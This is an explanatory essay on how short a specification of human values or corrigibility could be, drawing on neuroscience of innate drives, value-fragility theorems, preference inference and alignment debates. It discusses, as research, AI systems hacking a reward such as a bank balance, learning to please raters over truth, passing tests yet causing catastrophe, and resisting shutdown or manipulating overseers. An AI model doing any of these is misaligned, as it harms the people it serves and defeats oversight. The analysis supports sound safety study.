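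The proposal's illustration shows how much such an order depends on the designer. Finding the right sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices by trying every sequence could take 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. Four waypoints divide the sequence into five stretches of four choices each, which reduces the search to at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 attempts. But this works only if the searcher can recognise each waypoint on reaching it, so the designer has to supply a reliable test for every one. These tests provide most of the information that the searcher would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

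Designers are therefore limited by knowledge rather than by storage, because a short code can still be very hard to find. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) used genomes of only 54 numbers, which control the chemical signals that make simulated cells divide and connect. Of 50,000 random genomes, 95.3 per cent produced networks that balanced a pole on a cart poorly, while 1.5 per cent produced nearly perfect ones. A random search would therefore need about 65 tries to find a good genome. This is practical because the task is easy and a simulator can score every attempt. If only one genome in 2¹⁰⁰ worked, random search would not find it, even though it would be just as short.

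A score guided all these experiments. Shuvaev and colleagues used labelled digits, game points and speed. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, a process Zador describes as a test on countless quadrillions of individuals. A file that made a system honest might be no bigger than the 8 kilobytes that encode the digit network, but developers have no such score for honesty on questions that no rater can check.

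Mineault and colleagues also consider copying what evolution has already found, and suggest inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, neural recordings and comparisons between species. Most of that work is still to be done, and having the genome sequence has not made it easy. Biologists have had a finished human sequence for about two decades and still disagree about how much of it has a function. Designers would also have to decide which drives to leave out, and Mineault and colleagues name aggression and power-seeking among them.

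Some innate reactions would be fairly easy to specify by hand. A looming predator appears as a dark shape that grows quickly on the retina, and a few lines of code could detect one. Another person's interests don't correspond to any such pattern in the raw input, so a genome or a designer would need some way to refer to a concept that the learner does not yet have.

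## How innate circuits can refer to concepts not yet learned

Innate circuits face the access problem, which is that a rule fixed before learning cannot refer to a concept whose place in the learner's memory is not yet settled. A mouse genome can connect a detector for growing dark shapes to a circuit that makes the animal run, because nerve fibres from the eye follow much the same route in every mouse. A concept such as "my partner is cheating on me" has no such fixed location, because it forms during a person's life, in connections that differ from one brain to the next.

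An innate circuit can't be given a learned concept's address in advance, because the address would differ from person to person and wouldn't exist until the person had learned the concept. The address could still be short: if a single neuron held the whole concept, which is unlikely, its address would take only about 37 bits.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, set out this problem in 2022, starting with an AI example. Suppose engineers want a system that values trees. They expect it to learn a fairly human concept of a tree, so they would like to write a reward that counts the trees in its model of the world, but they can't do this before training because they don't know which circuits will hold the concept or in what form.

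Turner argued that the genome likewise cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death. Nor can it specify detectors for thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner or meeting someone of higher status. It could specify a detector for cute faces, because that circuit could take its input from cells in the retina.

Genes can still influence how people feel about death. They help to build the whole brain, concepts included, much as engineers indirectly shape a trained network by choosing its data and training procedure. Turner denies only that a hard-wired circuit picks out the thought directly. He argued that at least one of three things must be true:

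1. The access problem has a solution that AI developers could use, and the genome found it.
2. The genome solves the problem in a way that AI developers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly refer to most of the interesting concepts and events in a human mind.

Turner defends the third option. If he is right, people come to fear death and love their families through some simpler, indirect process, and developers might be able to use a similar one.

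One objection is that concepts may form in predictable places, so the genome could wire a circuit to the usual location of "person". In sighted people, edge detectors form in a known area at the back of the brain, and the areas for shapes and people might follow in a reliable arrangement. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their circuit would connect to the wrong place. If caring about others depended on such a circuit, blind people would care less, and there is no sign that they do.

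This is good evidence against a circuit that relies on location alone but, as Turner accepts, it doesn't rule out one that finds the concept in some other way. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

### Older signals and crude cues

Some critics replied that evolution could build on signals other than sights and sounds. Long before any animal had a cortex, bodies had control systems for hunger, injury and mating. Signals from these systems reach the newer parts of the brain along fixed routes, and a brain that learns to predict its inputs will learn to predict these signals too. The thought of a stranger with a knife can then set off the body's alarm system, even though no gene encodes the concept of a knife.

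Turner conceded that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts. Bodily signals do add to the list of fixed addresses, and innate circuits could use a racing heart to refer to danger. It is harder to think of a bodily signal that indicates "this person is cheating me" before someone has learned to recognise cheating.

Another reply was that a crude innate cue can train a learned detector and then give way to it. Filial imprinting seems to work like this. A gosling fixes on an object it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, normally its mother, and then follows it around. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, sketches a circuit that could produce this behaviour:

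1. An innate image detector responds to anything roughly mother-like.
2. While it responds, it sends a training signal to a separate predictor, which adjusts its connections until the current view produces a high score.
3. When the critical period ends, the training signal stops and the predictor keeps the connections it has.
4. The predictor's output runs along a genetically specified line to circuits that reward the gosling for staying near whatever produces a high score.

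The genome does not have to describe this particular mother. It specifies where the predictor's output goes, and learning determines which inputs matter. Byrnes finds the sketch plausible but says he has not read enough of the imprinting literature to know whether it is correct.

Imprinting also fails in the way we would expect from this circuit. Goslings separated from their mothers will imprint on people, boots or boxes, because so many things match the innate cue. If the predictor stops learning after the critical period, meeting a real goose later will not correct the mistake. Humans may have a similar weakness. People tend not to feel sexual attraction towards those they grew up with. This helps them avoid mating with close relatives, but it fails when the relatives grew up apart.

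Turner thinks the access problem never arose for imprinting, because imprinting starts from something the animal can see. This is true of the cue, but the detector that training produces responds to one individual, whose appearance could not be encoded in genes. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as access.

A chain of such steps could reach concepts further from the original cue. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012. The model starts with an innate cue for one object moving another, and labels the likely mover as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it can learn to judge where people are looking if it also has an innate face detector, using the assumption that eyes tend to point towards hands. Gaze direction could then help an infant learn what its caretaker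 is paying attention to.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has built a model of the whole brain around this kind of training. In his model, a learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start random, and its early outputs are useless. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem whose innate circuits supply reflexes, drives and rewards.

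The steering subsystem has its own senses. Mammals have a visual cortex, which learns, and a mostly innate visual area called the superior colliculus. Byrnes thinks mammals need both, though some writers regard the duplication as clumsy design. His reason is the access problem: the visual cortex may well learn to represent growing dark shapes, but the genome cannot connect an escape reflex to neurons whose role is not yet settled.

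Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, link the two subsystems. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as flinching, crying or getting goosebumps, from the concepts active in the learning subsystem. Suppose the steering subsystem makes a child flinch whenever something small and dark skitters towards her. In a simplified version of the learning rule, the assessor predicts a flinch by adding up the weights of the active concepts. After each event, the weight of every active concept changes by half the prediction error.

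| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Weight of "spider" | Weight of "shed" | Weight of "bath" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the shed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shed, no spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spider in the bath | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bath, no spider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

After four events, "spider" has by far the largest weight, although the rule contains nothing about spiders. If another child's brain stored the concept in different neurons, the same rule would give those neurons the largest weight. When somebody tells the first child there is a spider on her back, the concept becomes active even though she sees no skittering shape, and the assessor sends a prediction of 0.75 to the steering subsystem.

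The steering subsystem usually follows such predictions, which is why a person's mouth waters before the food arrives. It overrides them when its own circuits receive strong evidence against them, and these overrides retrain the assessor. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away, which it suddenly did after about 15 minutes of terror. He went on to enjoy working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit shut off an alarm that had gone on too long, and that this correction retrained the assessor. He admits that this explanation is highly speculative.

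In this model, innate circuits could also refer to other people's feelings. An assessor that has learned to predict a cringe from the thought "I am being punched in the stomach" should respond weakly to "he is being punched in the stomach", because the two thoughts share some neurons. The steering subsystem then receives a signal about someone else's pain on a line that innate circuits can use.

Those circuits can use the signal in different ways. One might make another person's distress unpleasant, while another might make a rival's distress enjoyable. Byrnes suspects that nearly all social instincts, from kind to cruel, use such signals. A system could therefore understand other people's feelings very well and still be motivated to harm them.

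The details remain unsettled. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) adds innate visual cues, involuntary attention and changes in learning rate to the account, and he calls the result a sketch. In the Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says he has no good answers about which reward functions would lead to a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness.

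### Laughter as a worked example

Byrnes works out one innate reaction, laughter, in more detail in *A Theory of Laughter* (2024). He starts from the common view that laughter evolved as a signal of play, like the bow a dog makes before a mock fight to help keep it from becoming a real one. He proposes that the steering subsystem triggers laughter when it has some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety.

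Tickling fits this rule well. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot such as the neck is evidence of danger, and the company of a trusted friend is evidence of safety. You cannot tickle yourself because you expect the touch. If the tickling becomes too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety and the fun stops.

Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, where the mild danger comes through the senses. As a child learns more, the laughter assessor can learn to predict the reaction from abstract situations, such as a friend's teasing or a remark that almost breaks a taboo. Much adult laughter has little to do with jokes. The psychologist Robert Provine's assistants recorded conversations in public places and found that a typical remark just before a laugh was "I'll see you guys later!", and they judged only 10 to 20 per cent of such remarks to be even remotely humorous.

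"Danger" and "safety" are loose enough to fit almost any case, and Byrnes grants that a sceptic could fairly call the theory unfalsifiable. But he has revised it at least once. In December 2024 he dropped the original rule's additional requirement for evidence of a social situation, after concluding that it would wrongly imply that autistic people never laugh.

Marblestone writes that researchers have found the laughter circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes says he cannot identify the neurons that carry out his rule. Rats without a cortex still play much as other rats do, which suggests that the basic circuitry lies deeper in the brain. In one experiment, destroying a small cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus reduced rat laughter more than tenfold, but Byrnes thinks that this cluster probably controls defensive behaviour and that the damage may have spread beyond it. BrainFacts' *No Laughing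 (Gray) Matter* reports that people with laughing seizures often have damage in the hypothalamus, but that the damage can also be in the frontal or temporal poles, which are part of the cortex.

### Cell types and training signals

The best evidence for a division between learning and steering comes from counts of cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort neurons by their active genes. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the most types. In the learning regions, the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons because different areas mostly repeat the same types, while in the steering regions it grows faster.

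We would expect this from Byrnes's model. A learning system can expand by copying the same units, but an innate circuit needs particular neurons to connect to particular partners without experience to guide them. Distinct cell types, each with its own surface proteins, make that possible.

The atlas data do not depend on Byrnes, but Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent of his views. Much of the variety may have nothing to do with rewards. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. The counts support the claim that deep structures contain a great deal of innate circuitry, but they provide little evidence about thought assessors.

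Fruit flies provide more direct evidence for separate training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Marblestone, each signalling to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. An array of assessors would need this kind of layout. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a sung note is closer to or further from the song the bird learned from its tutor, so a training signal can depend on a learned memory. Neither finding shows that human social instincts work this way.

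The most disputed assumption is that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among its opponents, along with anyone who compares evolution to pretraining. Zador's claim that brains are highly structured at birth also counts against it. If the cortex had innate areas for people or objects, the genome could refer to more concepts by fixed locations in the brain, and the access problem would be smaller. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

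### Knowledge stored as rewards

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggests that most of the compact knowledge that evolution stored in the genome lies in reward and loss functions, with less in the architecture. AI developers tend to favour mathematically simple training objectives, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many specialised objectives, which different areas use at different stages of development.

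This would help explain how a small genome can produce a capable brain. A program for an eight-layer transformer is hardly longer than one for a three-layer transformer, so a bigger cortex may need few extra genes. Patel adds that a reward function can be a single line of code, and a thousand such lines would take up little space. Thought assessors extend the rules in these lines to learned concepts, so a rule about skittering shapes also comes to cover the word "spider".

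But a line of code can be short only if the functions it calls already exist. "If something small skitters towards you, flinch" works only if something else already detects skittering. Patel raised a version of this objection, that the steering subsystem needs its own visual system. Marblestone agreed, and said this was all the more reason for so much of the genome to go into wiring that subsystem. He calls his view a hunch, accepts that architecture may contribute too, and does not know how much of the genome serves either purpose.

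### The same problem for AI designers

A designer who writes a reward function before training can refer only to things with a known address, such as a sensor reading, a game score or a bank balance, which rules out "do what my supervisor wants". Byrnes warns that a reward for increasing the bank balance might work well until the system became capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

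The designer could copy imprinting by using a crude cue to train a detector for the concept. A gosling's cue works because the first large moving thing it sees is almost always its mother, though a gosling can imprint on a boot instead. An obvious cue for honesty is a human rater's approval, but a detector trained on approval could learn "what the rater will believe" instead of "what is true". Nobody has shown that approval indicates honesty as reliably as the gosling's cue indicates its mother.

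A developer who starts from a pretrained model may avoid much of the access problem. The concept already exists somewhere in the network, so the developer can look for it by comparing the network's internal activity on true and false statements. A small detector trained on that activity is much like a thought assessor, with a person supplying the training signal. Using words is even easier, because the developer fixes a language model's vocabulary before pretraining. The word "honest" therefore always enters the model at a known place, and pretraining connects it to whatever the model has learned about honesty.

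This weakens the claim that specifying safe conduct requires referring to concepts the learner does not yet have. It does not make the model honest, because a model can understand honesty without acting honestly.

Byrnes also doubts that reading concepts out of a network would be enough for the brain-like systems he expects, which would go on learning while in use. Some learned concepts may be too hard to describe, and there could be millions to check. The concepts would also keep changing, so developers would have to pause the system repeatedly to find them again, while less careful competitors let theirs run. If a model's weights stay fixed after release, its concepts don't change during use, but each new round of training can change them.

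## Whether human values have a short description

Honesty is only one of the things people care about, and a system that acted for them unsupervised would need some specification of the rest. How long that specification has to be depends on whether it describes the drives people are born with, describes the values they hold as adults, or states a rule that refers to those values without listing them.

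### Drives, values and rules that refer to them

A liking for sweet food is an innate drive. If a woman bakes her grandmother's honey cake every New Year, the value she places on doing so comes partly from that drive and partly from her family and a tradition. The short instruction "Help her keep up the customs she cares about" refers to this value without describing it.

The innate drives that generate our values probably have a short description. *The big picture of alignment (talk part 1)* argues from the small size of the genome that they are no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors. If each took 8 kilobytes, like the small network that generated a digit classifier, a hundred would take 800 kilobytes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why evolution gave us many separate drives instead of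 the single goal of reproducing. An animal with only that goal would have needed to know what leads to reproductive success, and biologists worked much of this out only in the last century.

Adult values are another matter. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which admits to a good deal of speculation, describes them as mainly concepts that people learn through language and that low-level rewards then tie to behaviour. Steven Byrnes's model of a steering subsystem that trains learned predictors has the same consequence. Writing K for description length, we have roughly

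K(adult values) ≤ K(drives) + K(learning rule) + K(experience) + constant

Short drives make only the first term small. A person needs 10 to 100 million words to learn a language, which amounts to about 6 to 60 megabytes at roughly 5 bits per word. Most of that information is unrelated to values, but the length of the drives does not limit how much is related. A commenter on the essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that, in both brains and AI systems, a simple reward function can train complicated values if the training data are complicated.

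The same commenter qualifies this by noting that short programs can simulate whole worlds, as in the malign prior argument, so a program that simulated ours and read off its inhabitants' values might be quite short. Nobody could run such a program, so the useful question is how short a description can be if a real computer has to use it.

### Yudkowsky's claim that value is complex and fragile

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that nobody can write a short goal that leads an AI to do the right thing without further human input. His exact statement of the thesis does not cover impractical computations, such as rerunning evolution. It also allows what he calls "meta" solutions, such as a rule telling the AI to learn what people value.

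His main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Some of these look like means to others. For example, freedom often makes people happier. But a powerful AI told to maximise happiness might not protect freedom, because it would look for the most effective way to produce happiness, and might fill the world with brains set permanently to bliss.

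Ruling out that outcome requires another instruction. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that next proposes putting a person in a convincing simulation. Its designers explain that friendships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers did not imply.

He contrasts this with finding out what is true. Evolution selected our ancestors for locating fruit and spotting enemies, yet their descendants worked out how planets move, because the same few principles of reasoning apply to both. If values don't follow from a few principles in the same way, an AI that makes good moral judgements in training may make bad ones on unfamiliar problems.

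Yudkowsky also appeals to the fact that few strings compress well. This is weak support because it applies to strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise at random. The examples of separate values are more persuasive, though they don't show whether the full description would take a kilobyte or a gigabyte. Katja Grace presses this question in her essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?*

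Yudkowsky makes a separate claim that value is fragile. If a full specification took 1,000 bytes, he thinks an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the friend.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives three examples of what an AI might do if it lacked part of human values. An AI that lacked only our dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. If it valued the feeling of discovery or love but not the reality, it might produce only the feelings. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it might fill the universe with achievements that nobody enjoys, although he is unsure whether that is possible. He claims only that several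 such omissions would be fatal, not that every one would. All three examples assume an AI powerful enough to reshape the world around its goal.

### When a nearly correct goal leads to catastrophe

The outcome depends on the size of the error, where it lies and how hard the system optimises. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model this with two functions, one for the value that people assign to each state of the world and one for the value that an AI agent assigns. Training guarantees some similarity between the two, and the agent then makes the states it values highly more and more probable. They call the agent's function η-catastrophic if the expected human value ends up at or below η as the agent's power grows without limit, whatever optimisation method the agent uses. The function is fully catastrophic if η is the lowest value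 that people assign to any state.

They consider three tests that an agent might have to pass before release. One limits the share of states that people and the agent value differently. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches:

| Switch settings | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
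| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states in four, but it will cause the crash. If people regard no state as perfect, a fully catastrophic agent can pass any test that allows an error in even one state. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ states, so an allowed error rate of one in a million is too lenient. The test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to misjudge all of those states.

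Another test applies to a world that varies continuously, and allows small differences from human values everywhere and larger ones in rare states. A fully catastrophic agent can always pass this test, however strict the limits. Adding a very narrow spike to the human value function at the worst state makes that state the agent's favourite, and a narrow enough spike will almost never show up in testing.

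Under the last test, the agent must care about everything people care about. Cross and colleagues describe value as a function of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats. They require the agent to prefer more of each attribute when the others stay the same, but it can trade them off differently than people do. They prove that an η-catastrophic agent can pass if and only if people give a value of η or less to some point on the frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases.

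For example, a restaurant might be able to achieve any customer satisfaction a and number of meals b, on suitable scales, with a² + b² ≤ 1. If people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, the agent chooses an outcome worth about 1.79 to people, which is 80 per cent of the best possible value, √5 (about 2.24). The worst point on the frontier for people is a = 0 and b = 1, which is worth 1, or about 45 per cent of the best. Some agent that cares about both attributes will choose that point, but none will do worse in the limit. Getting the trade-off wrong in this example therefore loses a lot of value, but not all of it. Full catastrophe under this test requires an unusual set of possible outcomes, containing a point that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other.

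These theorems show that catastrophic agents can pass, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the agent with the spike is rather contrived. They suggest estimating the risk with a simplicity prior, but point out that the estimate would depend on the choice of universal computer. "What people value, except that the worst state counts as the best" is only slightly longer than "what people value", so the risk depends largely on how heavily training penalises a few extra bits.

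The results also assume unlimited optimisation. A quantilizer, by contrast, picks at random from, say, the best 10 per cent of available actions instead of always taking the best one. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can be safe even if we would not be happy to see its motivations optimised extremely hard. If he is right, a much rougher description of human values could be enough for a safe system.

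### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

A designer could avoid writing down human values by telling an AI to infer them from what people do. This instruction is short, but it assumes that behaviour reveals goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

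They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and can call or fold. If she calls, the better hand wins the pot, and if she folds, Bob gets it. Her cards are strong, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and believe from his manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are opposites.

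Other explanations work for any behaviour at all:

| How Alice chooses | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Call |
| Perfect anti-planner: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Call |
| Indifferent planner: calls whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Call |

An AI that took over Alice's hand and maximised the reward would call under the first row, fold under the second, and have no reason to prefer either under the third. The same three explanations extend to everything Alice does. For the perfect planner, the reward is 1 for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for anything else.

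These degenerate explanations are also short. Anyone who has the intended planner and reward can compute Alice's behaviour by applying one to the other, and can then build a degenerate pair from the behaviour with a few more lines of code. Therefore

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(intended pair) + c

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, so the intended goals and their exact opposites have nearly equal description lengths.

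However, "nearly equal" lengths are not enough for the argument. If a degenerate pair is 20 bits longer than the intended one, a universal prior gives it only about a millionth of the weight, and the simpler pair is the right one. To show that simplicity favors a wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need the intended pair to be longer, which they conjecture. They argue that the intended pair has to record every bias, including how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate compared with wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and centuries of work have produced no simple rule for deciding.

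Critics reply that the intended pair can contain all this and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. A similar argument would suggest that we cannot find the laws of physics by favouring simple explanations, since "the laws make everything happen exactly as it did" also fits every observation. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but the analogy is imperfect because physics seems to have real laws that we can separate from the starting conditions, while a brain may have no separate part that holds its goals. The shortest program for Alice's behaviour might then be a model of her brain, and somebody would still have to decide which parts are goals and which are mistakes.

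Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as a program that produces the behaviour directly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similar in length excludes the three pairs in the table but not others that divide the complexity differently. Examining how Alice reasons could help, since she probably wants money if she bases her calculation on her cards, and probably wants Bob if she bases it on his manner. But this works only if we know what the parts of her calculation refer to.

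Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what kinds of mistakes they make. A common one is that people are noisily rational, choosing an action a with probability proportional to e^(βR(a)), where β is positive. If Alice calls nine times in ten in similar hands, the reward for calling must exceed the reward for folding by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β. Assuming noisy rationality rules out the anti-planner, but it treats consistent mistakes as preferences. If Alice calls too often because she always underestimates Bob, the method may conclude that she enjoys losing money. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a more flexible method that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors.

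People judge one another's goals every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives little information about how long a description of these assumptions would be. It could be quite short for a system that already has human concepts, but the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

### Whether values pass through few dimensions

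*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* is more hopeful, proposing that evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. An AI might need far fewer examples to learn human values if they have about ten dimensions rather than a thousand. The essay takes its numbers from a theorem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

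Abbeel and Ng consider an apprentice that watches an expert, such as a driver, whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features. The features might include staying in lane and avoiding collisions. The apprentice does not know the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will perform within ε of the expert if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and a value closer to 1 gives more importance to later rewards. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in the essay, the formula gives:

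| | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |

The factor k accounts for a 100-fold saving, and the logarithm for a further 1.77-fold. The essay rounds the product to about 200 and concludes that learning a thousand-dimensional set of values would be hopeless.

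But Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations are enough, and fewer might also be enough. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire later proved a bound for a similar method without the factor k outside the logarithm, and they believe the improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's method too. Under this bound, reducing 1,000 features to 10 would cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of only about 1.8. The reduction is small because every demonstration provides information about the averages of all the features at once.

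This removes most of the numerical argument for a bottleneck, though it makes complex values look easier to learn. Both bounds assume that the right features are already known, and finding them is much of the difficulty with human values. Abbeel and Ng's method is also designed to match the expert's performance, mistakes included, and does not necessarily recover the expert's goals.

A commenter on the essay objects that a concept represented in few dimensions need not have a short description. A language model may represent goodness along a single direction in its internal activity, but it may also have a single direction for "elephant", and one number would not explain elephants to an alien. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains the concept. Another commenter replies that a model with 8 billion parameters seems to capture goodness fairly well, along with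 everything else it has learned, so 8 gigabytes should be enough for an approximate description. That is an upper limit, but it is more than ten times the capacity of the human genome.

The essay suggests a way to test whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of someone's answers to questions about values should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. A positive result would show how many dimensions people's values vary along, but not how long it takes to describe each one.

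### A simpler target: willingness to be corrected

Designers might not need to specify human values if they could build a system that helps people correct it. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and helps its overseers find its mistakes. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that corrigibility might have "a relatively simple core or central principle". A system with this core would reason as if its understanding of its purpose might be wrong in ways it could not anticipate, and so would aim to let people observe and change it.

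Paul Christiano argues that corrigibility can also tolerate errors. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he points out that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences, so an agent with a distorted copy of its overseer's values will tend to pass on the distortion. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own still differ from them. Its successors could thus become more corrigible over time, which Christiano describes as a broad basin of attraction.

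If he is right, designers need fewer bits because any disposition that leads into the basin will do. If one candidate disposition in a million led there, 20 bits would be enough to select one that did. Nobody has measured this fraction, and the argument assumes that the initial error does not affect the system's wish to be corrected.

There are also reasons to doubt that the core of corrigibility is simple. A corrigible system must not manipulate its overseers into approving whatever it does, so it needs to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI as overriding someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her own goals badly. Applying this definition requires knowing her goals, which corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary. They also show that an AI trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as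 well as possible may have reason to take control away from her.

Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but that training on labelled examples is unlikely to find it. His reason is that almost any other goal gives a capable system an incentive to resist correction, because the system is less likely to achieve that goal if people change it or shut it down. The 2025 post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that much of MIRI's confidence that alignment is hard comes from its researchers' work on corrigibility. Their failed attempts show that a solution is not obvious, but they are limited evidence that none exists.

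A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objects that the predicted resistance has not appeared. The prediction on Arbital was that a system would, by default, start looking for ways to avoid shutdown once it understood that shutdown would stop it from acting. The commenter thinks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 understands this perfectly well, and invites anyone to predict that it will hack the company to prevent its retirement. This is a fair challenge to the claim about when the problem should appear, but it is weaker evidence that such models have the simple core, because their compliance also fits the rule "give way as long as resistance would fail".

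## How few bits adapt a pretrained model

Developers usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned what people mean by "honest" or "let me correct you", so the specification length that matters is the number of bits they still have to add. Researchers have measured this number for several skills, and there is some evidence about behavior too.

The measurements grew out of a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) proposed. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it what style of answer to give. *LIMA* turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with just 1,000 example prompts and responses. Critics replied that on many tasks a model keeps improving well beyond its first thousand examples, so later training must add more than style. Either side could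 be right, depending on what counts as knowledge.

### Measuring a task in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, avoid the word "knowledge" and count bits instead. In their terms, a task consists of a range of possible questions and a rule for scoring the answers. For a task T, a target score s and a model with weights θ, they define two lengths:

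C(T, s) = length of the shortest program that scores at least s

C(T, s | θ) = length of the shortest such program if it can also use θ

A program that solves word problems about apples and oranges from scratch has to handle English as well as arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. If the program can use a language model, it only needs to contain whatever gets the model to solve the problems properly.

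The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, the first length is large and the second is small. Including the target score also addresses the critics' point, because the last few percentage points may take far more bits than the first fifty. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off below which a change counts as superficial, so they plot length against score without setting one.

Nobody can calculate either length exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. But the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper limit, since the shortest such program cannot be longer. The researchers look for short programs in three ways.

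One kind of program stores a prompt, which consists of instructions or worked examples that go before every question. It compresses the prompt using the model's predictions, so words to which the model assigns high probability take very few bits.

Another kind stores training examples, compressed in the same way. The program decodes a batch of examples, trains the model on it and moves on to the next batch, much as in prequential coding. The model answers questions only after training on all the batches.

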